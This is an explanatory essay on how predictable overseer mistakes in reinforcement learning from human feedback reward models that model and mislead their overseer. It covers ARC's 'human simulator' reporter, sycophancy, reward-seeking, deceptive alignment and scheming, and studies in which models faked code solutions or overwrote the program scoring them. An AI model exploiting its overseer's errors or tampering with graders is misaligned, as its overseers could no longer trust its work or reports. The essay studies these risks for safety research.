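# Overseer mistakes as a reward for modeling the overseer instead of the task

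## How overseers train AI models, and the argument about their mistakes

Companies build the AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants in two broad stages. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This gives it language and a great deal of knowledge, but no reliable tendency to do what people ask. In the second stage, the model produces an answer or a piece of work, an overseer judges it, and a training procedure adjusts the model to make approved work more likely. The overseer can be a person, a computer program, another AI model, or a person with an AI model's help.

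Overseers sometimes make predictable mistakes. When they do, a model can earn more reward in training by giving the answer its overseer will approve than by giving the true one. Several researchers argued in the early 2020s that this flaw affects the whole training method, and that it becomes dangerous once models know more than the people who judge them. Their argument has four steps, and the main difficulty is judging how far each one holds for real overseers and models.

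### Training on judgments

Ajeya Cotra's introduction for lay readers, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, describes training as a loop. Developers give the model an example of the task, score its attempt with a number called the reward, and adjust the strengths of the connections inside the model so that it would have earned a higher reward. They repeat this millions or billions of times. Training a model on scores for its own attempts is called reinforcement learning, and the way the model responds to different situations is called its policy.

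The reward is a single number with no explanation attached. Nothing in the loop compares the output with the truth except through the overseer.

A program can score some tasks, by running tests on a piece of code or checking who won a game. No program can tell whether advice is sound or a summary is fair, so developers turn to people, or to another AI model that scores the outputs directly. An automated overseer that scores outputs during reinforcement learning is called a grader. People are slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning needs a very large number of verdicts, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the human verdicts and do the scoring. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as collecting feedback, fitting the reward model,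 and then optimizing the main model against it. Developers repeat these steps many times.

Raters often give feedback by comparing two answers, A and B, and picking the better one. The reward model gives the answers scores r(A) and r(B), and the common method of fitting it sets the chance that a rater picks A at 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If A scores 2 points higher than B, that chance is about 88 percent. In the last step, the developers adjust the main model to raise the average score of its outputs, usually with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

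Suppose that on some kinds of questions raters pick the wrong answer 88 percent of the time, perhaps because it sounds more confident. (Casper and colleagues note that models trained this way can sound confident when they are incorrect, and that people may rate them higher for it.) A well-fitted reward model will score the wrong answer 2 points above the right one, because it accurately reproduces the raters' judgments, including their error. Now suppose instead that raters know the right answer but slip unpredictably on 12 percent of comparisons. These slips make the comparisons noisier, but the reward model will still score the right answer 2 points above the wrong one.

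A model trained on a reward model will learn to exploit it just as it would have exploited a person. A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue about this argument, soon sees this after considering a way to keep the main model from practicing on the raters. In this scheme, people score a fixed collection of described outcomes, developers fit a reward model to the scores, and the main model trains on that reward model.

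### When models outgrow their judges

These methods work tolerably as long as the overseer can tell good work from bad. Casper and colleagues doubt that people can do this on hard tasks, and think no refinement of the method will fully solve the problem. They cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries of passages missed over half of the critical errors. Perry and colleagues found the same year that people overlook security holes that AI coding assistants introduce.

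Cotra illustrates where this leads with an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can interview candidates, or give them a trial period and see how things seem to go. But a candidate who only wants to please the child, or who has plans of his own, will pass any test the child can think up.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising models effectively with limited time and expertise. The leading family of proposals is AI-assisted oversight, in which AI models help a person judge outputs. Another model might criticize an answer before the person rules on it, or two models might argue opposite sides in front of the person. A model can also check facts, or break a large task into pieces small enough for someone to inspect. If the helpers improve along with the model in training, the overseer might keep pace. When Cotra wrote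 about these methods in 2022, she saw no strong evidence yet that supervision could be made to keep up reliably.

### The argument

A classroom example illustrates most of the argument. A biology teacher learned from an old textbook that the tongue tastes sweetness only at its tip and bitterness only at its back. In fact, taste buds all over the tongue respond to every basic taste. One question on her twenty-question test covers this, and she always marks the true answer wrong. Two students know the material equally well. One answers every question truthfully and scores nineteen. The other has noticed what the teacher believes, so she gives the teacher's answer to that question and scores twenty. Nobody could tell the two students apart from their answers to the other nineteen questions.

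If the teacher had only been tired and had marked one answer in twenty wrong at random, both students would have lost a point on average. The classmate's insight would not have helped her, because no available feature would have predicted the mistakes. Her advantage depends on systematic mistakes, which can be predicted from features of the question or the answer.

Like the truthful student, a model with a task-tracking policy gives the answer it takes to be true or does the work that was asked for. Like the classmate, a model with an overseer-modeling policy represents how the overseer judges and gives whatever it expects the overseer to approve.

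1. Overseers make systematic mistakes.
2. On the cases where they do, predicting the verdict earns more reward than being right.
3. Training finds the policy that earns more, and keeps it.
4. That policy then misleads the overseer wherever the overseer can be fooled.

It is hard to dispute that human overseers make systematic mistakes. Casper and colleagues list common misconceptions, false memories and shortcuts taken under time pressure. They add that mistakes can be correlated across raters, so hiring more raters does not average the errors away. It is much less clear how often such mistakes occur on the tasks that matter.

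Step 2 follows almost by arithmetic. If the reward depends on the overseer's verdict and the verdict is predictably wrong, a model earns more reward by accurately predicting the verdict than by giving the true answer. The size of the difference is still an open question, and it might be one mark in twenty or one in a million.

The claim that training finds the policy with the higher reward depends on how gradient descent, the procedure that makes the small adjustments, behaves in practice. Gradient descent pushes toward higher reward, but it may settle on a policy that gets slightly less because that policy was easier to reach. This is probably the weakest point in the argument.

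People worry that the model will mislead the overseer, which depends on what it does outside the cases it trained on. The classmate's habit does little harm on a biology test. But the teacher may later rely on her for something the teacher cannot check. She has learned to say what the teacher already believes, so she will do that there too, and the teacher could not have predicted it from her excellent marks.

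People disagree about how much harm this does. The questioner in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* grants that a reward model fitted to human ratings will be wrong in places, but asks why that should be catastrophic rather than just harmful in those places. His partner in the dialogue agrees that a reward model that is slightly wrong everywhere would do no great harm. He worries that human ratings are very far from what people want in many situations, and that strong optimization will lead to those situations. The questioner also points out that ratings reward a good deal of real quality as well as the appearance of it, so some of what people want should end up in the model's motives. That objection seems fair, though a policy can serve its overseer well on most questions and still be an overseer-modeling policy.

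### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early version of the argument in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital. In his example, two people are teaching an AI what a strawberry is. One places objects in front of its camera, and the other presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. If a few deceptively strawberry-shaped objects slip in, the concept that best fits the button presses becomes something closer to "whatever makes this woman think she sees a strawberry". Yudkowsky also imagines her slipping on a banana peel and accidentally pressing the button for a scarf. An AI that can see the peel on the floor can predict even that mistake, so the line between random and systematic mistakes depends partly on how much the model can observe.

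Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, considered the same problem in question-answering. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagined training an AI only on questions that people can answer reliably and hoping that it stays honest on the rest. One reason he doubted this strategy was that a policy that responds strategically to predictable errors in the training data fits the data better than an honest policy does. In the discussion of his preceding post, *A problem and three ideas*, he wrote that the policy that games the labels scores higher unless the two policies score exactly the same.

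The best-known statement of the argument followed in December 2021, when Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out ARC's view of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, people watch the camera footage and answer questions about it, and a part of the model called the reporter learns from their answers. They wrote that if the people ever make a mistake, training will prefer a reporter that copies it. They named this reporter the human simulator because it answers as a human observer would. The reporter learns from labels rather than by reinforcement, but the same reasoning applies to both because the score in each case measures agreement with the overseer.

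Christiano and colleagues then set mistakes aside for most of their report. Even with perfect labels, the human simulator and an honest reporter would get the same score on the training questions, and nobody knows which of the two training would produce. They regarded this tie as the deeper obstacle. They also accepted that a training method with some built-in lean toward honesty would still work if the share of errors were small enough, a weaker requirement than Christiano's earlier one of exact equality. Training could therefore produce a policy that models the overseer even without overseer mistakes, but mistakes break the tie in that policy's favor.

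Yudkowsky gives the bleakest version of the argument in item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He describes the mistakes of human raters as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictive account of human ratings must therefore include the errors, and it will correctly predict higher scores for the cases that trigger them. He concluded that an AI which perfectly learned and perfectly maximized those ratings would kill the people who gave them. That conclusion requires the four steps and a further assumption, that the AI has the power to pursue high ratings by any means.

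Cotra's essay of the same year, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, applied the argument to reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Its example is an AI trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would get more reward by hiding what it had worked out about the sun and the planets.

### Better overseers

If training rewards a model for predicting its overseer's mistakes, the obvious remedy is an overseer who makes fewer of them. The same authors disagreed about how much this would help. Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful. In their view, trouble arises only when a person is confidently wrong, so they proposed training an AI critic to point out how the person's answer might be mistaken. If the critic often leaves the person unsure, this does little harm, because the person can decline to judge and the honest answer is then not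 penalized. They imagined that training might need an error rate as low as one in a billion, and thought people could reach that level of confidence on a reasonable number of questions, particularly with someone pointing out the pitfalls.

Cotra expected the incentive to model the overseer to survive better oversight. In her account, a company that brings in more thoughtful raters gives its model an incentive to learn how to manipulate thoughtful raters, and the model will sometimes find ways that those raters don't know themselves well enough to notice and punish. Neither side had experiments to settle the point in 2021 or 2022. They disagreed about what happens to the mistakes as the overseer improves. The mistakes may become so rare that modeling the overseer brings too little extra reward for training to find it, or the ones that remain may be those that a capable model can spot and an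 AI-assisted overseer cannot.

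## What it means to model the overseer

The classmate in the biology example clearly models her teacher, because she knows what the teacher believes and writes it down. It is harder to say what modeling the overseer means for a neural network, which could earn the same marks for several different reasons. ARC's vault example is a good place to start because it specifies both what happens inside the model and what it answers.

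### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. The AI searches many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

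Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can only rate the footage. In one plan, the vault traps the thief. In another, the thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and leaves with the real one. The final footage looks the same, so people give both plans the same rating. But the predictor could foresee the second plan's footage only if its calculations somehow took account of the screen. To get at that knowledge, Christiano and colleagues propose that developers attach the reporter to the predictor's internal calculations and train it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

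The developers need questions whose answers people are sure of, so they use scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault. Its plans are simple enough to understand from the video, and any tampering with the camera is obvious. People label these scenes, and the reporter learns to match the labels. The developers hope the reporter will keep giving true answers when a much stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can follow its plans.

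At least two kinds of reporter would match the labels. To describe them exactly, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which learning the value of one changes the probabilities of the others. The person's net contains familiar variables, such as where the diamond is. The predictor's net may be completely different, perhaps with a variable for every point in space that records what is there. A real model would be much messier, but the ARC researchers doubted that this would make an honest reporter easier to train.

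The direct translator gives the answer a person should believe, by converting the predictor's conclusions into the person's terms. To find the diamond, it searches the points in space for the one with a diamond at it, then checks whether that point is inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The human simulator gives the answer a person would believe. It takes only the footage and the action sequence from the predictor, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

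As a made-up example, suppose the thief's plan uses the screen, and the predictor calculates a 2 percent chance that the diamond is still in the room. A person watching the footage sees the diamond on its pedestal. She thinks about one plan in a thousand would lose the diamond and still produce this footage, and she can't tell which plans those are, so she is 99.9 percent confident that the diamond is safe. The direct translator answers 2 percent, and the human simulator answers 99.9 percent. In a training scene where a clumsy thief knocks the camera over in full view, the two reporters would agree.

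If training produces the human simulator, asking it questions doesn't help. The vault's search will still favor plans that fool the camera, because the reporter's answers will support them. Christiano and colleagues suggested testing for such a reporter by comparing its answers about two nearly identical scenes, one with obvious tampering and one with no visible tampering. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the first, it may be reporting what people can see. But they also described a dishonest reporter that would pass this test by making its answers look consistent across scenes.

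### A reporter that reasons for itself

The human simulator in the vault example need not aim to please whoever is asking, although its name suggests that it does. On another reading, its fault is that it draws its own conclusions from the evidence a person would have, when it should report the information the predictor already has.

Without a predictor, a model trained only on questions that people can answer might sincerely try to get every answer right. But it would learn only what those questions require, and would fail on harder ones. The predictor is meant to solve this problem. It learns from camera footage that nobody has to understand or label, so it can learn things that people don't know. A reporter that works out its own answer from the footage doesn't use that knowledge. On this reading, the human simulator isn't hiding the theft, because it never detected it. A reporter of this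 kind could even use concepts unfamiliar to people and still match every label.

This seems right for ARC's main case, where the labels contain no errors. It also explains why ARC could count the human simulator as a failure without assuming it had a motive. Christiano and colleagues required only that the model as a whole contain better information than its answer gives. A model meets that requirement if its predictor correctly predicts the effects of a theft but its reporter says no theft occurred.

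Once the labels contain errors, a reporter that reasons well on its own loses reward, just as the direct translator does. A reporter could match the errors because it reasons as people do and has the same blind spots. It could also hold a description of how people judge, separate from its own view of the facts, and use that description to predict their errors.

In an appendix, the ARC researchers touched on a related distinction between a reporter that reuses the predictor's model of human behavior and one that develops its own. The predictor already needs a good model of how people behave if it is to predict scenes with people in them. The researchers expected the two reporters to behave alike in most respects, and thought the one with its own model would be harder to prevent. But whether a model shares its overseer's errors or only predicts them matters a great deal for the question of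 motive. Only a model that predicts them resembles the classmate, who knows how the tongue works.

### From habit to deception

Students might give the answer their biology teacher mistakenly believes for different reasons. One always picks whichever option sounds most like a textbook and has never thought about the teacher. Another knows what the teacher believes and writes it to get the mark. A third does so to keep the teacher's favor until she can get the key to the supply cupboard. A fourth might know what the teacher believes and write the true answer anyway. People often describe the corresponding AI models with the same few words, such as "sycophantic" or "gaming", but identifying each one takes different evidence.

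Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they believe or want to hear, at the expense of accuracy. The word describes a model's outputs, which habit alone can produce. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training will strengthen whatever makes the model agree, even if the model contains no information about raters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, groups sycophancy with long-windedness and formatting tricks as a surface feature that correlates with high scores. It puts models that treat the judge as something to manipulate in a separate class. Cotra has used the related word "sycophant" in a stronger sense, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats her sycophant as an example of a model that seeks reward.

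In coding, a model might learn the habit of marking every difficult test as one to skip, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from OpenAI and the AI testing organization Apollo Research. The model would collect its reward without considering how anyone scores its work.

Researchers can test whether a model represents its overseer or agrees out of habit by changing the overseer. If the new overseer is an examiner who marks agreement down, a model with the habit will keep agreeing, at least until further training removes the habit, while a model that represents its overseer can adjust as soon as it learns who is judging. One such test isn't conclusive, because a model could have learned to agree with most people and argue with anyone who sounds like an examiner. The evidence is stronger if the new overseer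 has a bias that the model never met in training and knows only from a description.

Models learn from writing that includes many human misconceptions, so a capable model can probably predict what people will get wrong. We should therefore not be surprised or alarmed to find that a model can represent its overseer's judgments. It matters more whether the model uses this ability when it decides what to answer.

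A model's written reasoning helps only a little here. In a post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is working on. They found that it increased during some of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 and newer models. But as Højmark and colleagues observe, a model could reason this way and then ignore what it had worked out about the grader, or even act against it, like the student who knows the teacher's mistake and writes the truth anyway. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

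Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some picture of its grader and its beliefs about what that grader rewards shape what it does. A well-known program that was supposed to finish a boat race instead learned to circle endlessly, hitting targets for points. It scored highly but was not reward-seeking in this sense, because it had no notion of a scoring process. The researchers use "grader" to include the automated overseer in reinforcement learning, the scorer of a test and a monitor that watches the model after release.

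Under their definition, reward-seeking is a matter of degree and depends on context. A model might rely on simple rules for keeping users happy in ordinary conversation, but reason carefully about graders when it gets a long programming task like those it trained on. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs.

The natural test for reward-seeking is to change only what the model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behavior changes to match. Højmark and colleagues built their measurements on this idea. The same test would show whether a reporter that copies people's errors shares their blind spots or predicts their verdicts. Suppose the developers convinced the reporter that new labelers know all about screens in front of cameras. It would start to mention the screen if it predicts the labelers' verdicts, but would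 answer as before if it shares the old labelers' blind spots.

### Seeking reward for its own sake, or for something else

Reward-seeking can be terminal or instrumental. In Højmark and colleagues' terms, a terminal reward-seeker treats reward or approval as an end in itself, while an instrumental one pursues approval to protect some other objective, perhaps because it wants to avoid modification or gain influence later. Deceptive alignment is an instrumental case, in which a model behaves as its overseers want during training to protect a different goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both kinds, because both adapt their behavior to the overseer while the overseer is present.

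Bad behavior without an overseer isn't enough to show that a model is deceptively aligned. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that behaves as its developers intend when it believes it is in training or under evaluation, and pursues its own goals when it believes it is not. But a terminal reward-seeker may also misbehave when nobody is grading, since the approval that guided it is no longer available. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to see that the bad behavior serves a consistent purpose, and that the same purpose explains why the model behaved well before.

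A test that makes the model choose between reward now and influence later would be more informative. According to Redwood Research, a classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the single task it is being scored on. It should therefore refuse to give up reward now to protect its goals from later training. A deceptively aligned model should sometimes accept that trade, but it will refuse if it recognizes the test.

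Reading the model's reasoning may not settle whether it seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal, either. Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept that metagaming "may be hard to classify definitively as terminal rather than instrumental", as quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical response to their post. A model could also begin to seek approval in order to protect some goal, then find that this works so well that it rarely needs to think about the goal. On most tasks, its reasoning would look exactly like that of a terminal reward-seeker.

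People who have thought about this tend to consider deceptive alignment less likely than reward seeking but more dangerous. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, a LessWrong post, rates models that seek reward within the episode as most likely and gives a moderate chance to models that look further ahead and guard their goals. In the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, one participant calls schemers far more dangerous than models that seek reward or something close to it. These judgments are based on how training works, and nobody has yet measured how often each kind of model arises.

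The argument about overseer mistakes holds without deceptive alignment, because a model that pursues only reward will mislead the overseer wherever the overseer can be fooled. A deceptively aligned model would also behave well on purpose until it no longer needed to, including on questions where the overseer makes no mistakes.

### Studying people to learn what they want

A good assistant also has to model people. If someone asks for a letter to a grieving friend, the assistant must predict how the friend and the sender will react to each phrase to write it well. So even if a model represents a person's judgments in detail, and that representation strongly influences its answers, this is not enough to show that the model is seeking approval.

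Suppose a model learns that graders reward a certain style of code and starts to write in that style. It may want the reward, or it may have concluded that users like the style, since graders presumably reward what users like. Højmark and colleagues call the second explanation belief transfer, and it spoiled their early experiments. In one, they had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that European law favored a particular way of building lists in Python. The model reasoned that OpenAI's leadership must support the law, and changed its code. To avoid this, they now describe two parties who want opposite things and see which one the model follows.

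The two motives lead to different answers when an overseer's verdict conflicts with what the overseer wants. The biology teacher wants her students to learn how the tongue works, and would thank a student who told her that her textbook was wrong. A model that studies her to help her would treat her marks as evidence of what she wants, but would disregard them on the question where it knows she has the facts wrong, while one that studies her for the marks would give the textbook answer. On a matter of taste, such as which of two poems she prefers, her verdict is most of what there is to know, so the two models would agree.

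The difference therefore appears only when the overseer is mistaken about something she cares about. In those cases, the helpful model loses reward each time it tells her something she doesn't believe. Developers can't count on a model's good intentions to last through training unless this loss is too small to matter.

A model's beliefs about what people want might also shift toward whatever earns reward. The LessWrong page for *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* describes models doing something like this in behavioral tests. The models are inclined to take an action that an assistant plainly shouldn't take, and they reason at length until they find an interpretation on which the developers wanted it. If that happens often, it will be hard to distinguish serving the developers from seeking reward, even with full access to the model's reasoning, because the model would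 sincerely report that it was doing what people wanted.

### An overseer who is always right

Suppose the teacher has an up-to-date textbook and never makes a mistake. The truthful student and the classmate then both score twenty. Likewise, with an overseer that never made mistakes, a task-tracking policy and an overseer-modeling policy would give the same answer to every question and earn the same reward. One could then ask whether the two policies still differ.

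Whether it matters that a model is modeling the overseer instead of doing the task depends on where the overseer is right. ARC's labels are perfect on the training questions, but people can't answer the harder questions that come later, and the two reporters disagree on those. The two policies can act differently only when the overseer is wrong or absent, and a widely used model will meet both conditions.

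Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model trained by a perfect grader could still go wrong when nobody grades it or when grades no longer influence it. They expect better behavior in those situations from a model that does the right thing for the right reason. But the participant who called schemers far more dangerous thought reward-seekers would more likely than not behave in use much as they had in training.

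These views may differ mainly over what a reward-seeking model will believe in deployment. If it assumes that someone might always be scoring its work, it will probably behave as it did in training. If it can tell deployment from training, nothing in its training determines what it will do then. A perfect training record can't show which will happen, and adding more training questions doesn't help, because a model that predicts its grader correctly will do well on those too. To find out what kind of policy they have trained, researchers have to change the model's beliefs about its grader or examine its internals.

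## Which mistakes pay, and how much

The classmate earned one extra mark in twenty because she knew what her teacher's textbook said about the tongue. The equivalent for an AI model is the reward gap, which is the average reward of the overseer-modeling policy minus that of the task-tracking policy. This gap depends more on whether the model can tell when the overseer is wrong than on how often the overseer is wrong.

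### Yes/no questions

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions, knows all the true answers, and earns 1 point whenever the overseer approves. A share p of the questions belong to a class that the model can recognize, such as questions about taste, and the overseer is wrong about each question in that class with probability q.

Within the class, the true answer wins approval whenever the overseer is right, which happens with probability 1 − q. The false answer wins approval with probability q. A model that switches from the true answer to the false one therefore gains q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, per question. Averaged over all the questions, this comes to:

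reward gap = p × (2q − 1) if q is more than one half, and 0 otherwise

The gap is never negative, because an overseer-modeling policy gives the same true answer as the truthful policy where the overseer is usually right. If the model can recognize several classes, the gains from each are added together. The formula and the example that follows are simple arithmetic, not results from the literature.

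Suppose the overseer is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions. Of these, 60 are of a recognizable kind, such as questions on which popular belief is mistaken, and the other 40 have no recognizable pattern. The truthful policy wins approval on 900 questions. The overseer-modeling policy gives the popular answer on the 60 and the true answer everywhere else, so it wins approval on all but the other 40, or 960 in total. The reward gap is 6 percentage points, which the formula also gives with p = 0.06 and q = 1.

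A real model will sometimes misjudge where the overseer goes wrong. If it mistakes ten other questions for members of the class and answers them falsely, and the overseer knows the right answers to all ten, its score drops to 950. Each false alarm lowers the score as much as a correct guess raises it, so a rule that picks out 120 questions doesn't improve the score if the overseer is wrong on only 60 of them.

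The reward gap between a policy that models the overseer and one that does the task depends on how many of the overseer's mistakes are recognizable, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to it. If all 100 mistakes were scattered, the gap would be zero, and if all 100 were recognizable, it would be 10 percentage points. An overseer who stopped making the 40 scattered mistakes would be right 94 percent of the time instead of 90, but the gap would stay the same because both policies would gain 4 percentage points.

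A model also gains from exploiting a systematic mistake only if the overseer is wrong more than half the time on that class of question. A model that knows the true answers gains nothing by exploiting an overseer who is wrong on 45 percent of the questions about some drug, though most people would call that a serious bias. The gain is small just above one half, at a tenth of a point per question when q = 0.55. An overseer who goes from always being wrong about a class to guessing at random removes the entire gain, even though random guessing is still poor judgment. How far AI help lowers q is a separate question.

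Both p and q depend on what the model can distinguish. Suppose the overseer is wrong on 40 of 100 medical questions. A model that can't tell these questions apart gains nothing from the mistakes. A more observant model might notice that 36 of the 40 mistakes fall among the 50 questions where one treatment sounds more natural than the other. Within those 50, q is 0.72, and giving the natural-sounding answer gains 36 points and loses 14, for a net gain of 22. Splitting a class more finely can raise the gap but never lower it, so more capable models will tend to face larger gaps under the same overseer. The slip on the banana peel in Yudkowsky's strawberry example is the extreme case.

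### Tone, scores and work the model can't do

The threshold of one half exists because, on a yes/no question, the model has to give up the true answer to gain reward from the overseer's mistake. For most chatbot requests, the model can give the true answer and also add whatever the overseer likes.

Suppose raters compare two equally accurate answers and pick the more assertive one 55 percent of the time. A reward model fitted in the usual way then scores the assertive answer about 0.2 points higher. If a right answer scores 2 points above a wrong one, this bias is far too weak to make a wrong answer win. But the model being trained can gain the 0.2 points on every answer by sounding more certain. Although the bias rarely changes a rater's choice, the model would win 55 comparisons in 100 instead of 50, which is nearly as large a gain as the 60 recognizable questions brought.

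The same goes for any graded score. If a grader gives a little extra credit for length, headings or a friendly opening, a model can raise its score by adding more of them until the grader starts to penalize them. Even a very weak bias has this effect, as long as adding the feature doesn't reduce anything else the grader rewards.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared answers written with different degrees of assertiveness and found that raters preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted how raters marked errors, so asking them to look for mistakes instead of giving an overall preference didn't remove the bias. The overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency, and preliminary evidence suggested that training on such scores makes models more assertive. The models of 2023 are obsolete, but raters probably still prefer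 confident answers.

An assertive tone is misleading when the model should say it is unsure, but it does no harm when the answer is right and well supported. A model trained to sound assertive may still know as much as before, but its users will be worse at telling its guesses from its knowledge.

The yes/no calculation also assumed that the model knows the true answer. Suppose instead that the model can solve a programming task honestly only 30 percent of the time, while a fake solution gets past the overseer 40 percent of the time. Faking then earns more reward on average, even though the overseer catches most fakes. On tasks like this, faking earns more whenever the overseer is more likely to approve a fake than the model is to succeed honestly, so the threshold can be far below one half on hard tasks.

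Exploitable grading mistakes are common in programming tasks scored by test suites. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of mistakes by automated graders, reports results on sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. On 28.5 percent of them, an attacker who could keep trying found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. A model gains little from such a patch on repairs it can do, but on the others the patch earns full reward and an honest attempt earns none. The survey also describes experiments in which models could overwrite the program that scored them. Their early attempts to do this failed and they went back to honest work, but later attempts succeeded, most readily where honest reward was scarce.

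Effort matters for a similar reason. If a shortcut and a proper solution both get full marks, the model gets no extra reward for learning the proper one. The model can learn to give the bad answer even if the overseer doesn't prefer it, as long as the overseer can't tell it from the good one and it is easier to produce.

### Heavy noise and the labels that survive it

One objection is that a few mistaken verdicts from an overseer seem unlikely to matter, because neural networks can learn from data in which most labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one. Even with nearly nine labels in ten wrong, accuracy on clean test images stayed above 90 percent. Networks trained on small color photographs, with ten random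 labels for each correct one, got more than 85 percent right.

The experiment worked because the correct label was still the most common one, by a small margin. With ten digits, a random label is right a tenth of the time. Among 101 labels for images of a seven, about 11 are "seven" and about 10 are each of the other digits. Rolnick and colleagues then skewed the noise toward particular wrong digits, and the networks still learned well as long as the correct label remained slightly more common than any wrong one. Performance fell when the most common wrong label became as frequent as the correct one.

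This is the same condition as in the formula, because with two possible answers, the right one is more common if and only if the overseer is wrong less than half the time. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for classifiers with unlimited data. If the noise is spread evenly over K possible labels, suitable networks approach the best achievable accuracy whenever the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. This threshold is 90 percent for ten labels and 50 percent for two.

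In these experiments, the wrong labels never depended on the image itself. A seven was equally likely to get a wrong label whether it was neat, messy or written with a bar through the middle. A biased labeler might instead call almost every barred seven a one. Since the network in the experiments learned the most common label for each kind of image, it would then learn to call barred sevens ones. Its overall accuracy might hardly drop, because barred sevens are a small share of the digits. Tolerance for noise therefore doesn't protect against this kind of mistake.

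Random mistakes make training slower and more expensive, but they don't make the network less honest or teach it anything false. With ten random labels per correct one, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 percent accuracy on digits. With fifty random labels per correct one, they needed about 10,000.

### Graders with planted mistakes

Training on image labels is very different from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts. Several groups have recently tested faulty graders, which they call verifiers, in the reinforcement learning setting. They mostly used mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers and the researchers can measure true performance separately.

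*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theory of random mistakes in which learning depends on the chance that the grader approves a right answer minus the chance that it approves a wrong one. If this difference is positive, the model learns, though more slowly as the difference shrinks. At zero the model drifts, and below zero its performance collapses. For a yes/no overseer who is wrong with probability q, the difference is 1 − 2q, the negative of the gain from copying the mistake. In the example of 1,000 questions, it is 0.8 overall but −1 within the 60 recognizable questions. A systematic mistake therefore makes training favor wrong answers on a small group of questions, and the overall average does not show this.

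Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the most optimistic case in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on 374 short programming problems with three tests each, and scored it on 90 others with a correct grader. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, and training compared the attempts within each group. In the main experiment, the grader had some probability of swapping passes and failures for an entire group.

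The model trained with a correct grader scored 0.890 out of 1. With up to 20 percent of groups inverted, the score stayed within 1 percentage point of that, and at 30 percent it was about 2 points lower. At 40 percent and above it dropped substantially. An inverted group pushes the model in the opposite direction, so inverting a share n of the groups leaves 1 − 2n of the original push on average, or 0.6 at 20 percent. The researchers note that their confidence intervals allow larger losses, and that mistakes on single attempts seemed to do more harm than mistakes on whole groups.

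They drew new random mistakes each time the model saw a problem, and they say that this leaves out persistent blind spots. The model could not predict from a problem or an attempt when the grader would make a mistake, so q was never above one half for any class it could recognize. Their result is good evidence that a model gains nothing from random mistakes, but it has little bearing on the biology teacher.

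The same paper also tested more natural mistakes. Instead of running the tests, a second AI model, the judge, read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best true score was 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's ratings rose. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and do not claim that the model had found a particular weakness, but one would expect ratings to rise and true scores to fall if it had.

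In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic mistakes in the grader used to train models on arithmetic with several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Two small open models began with about a fifth of the answers right and reached 86 and 94 percent after training with a correct grader. In other runs, the grader made one kind of mistake throughout. The percentages are the share of new questions answered correctly after training.

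| Grader's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Approves half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of the right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Approves wrong answers within 10 percent of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
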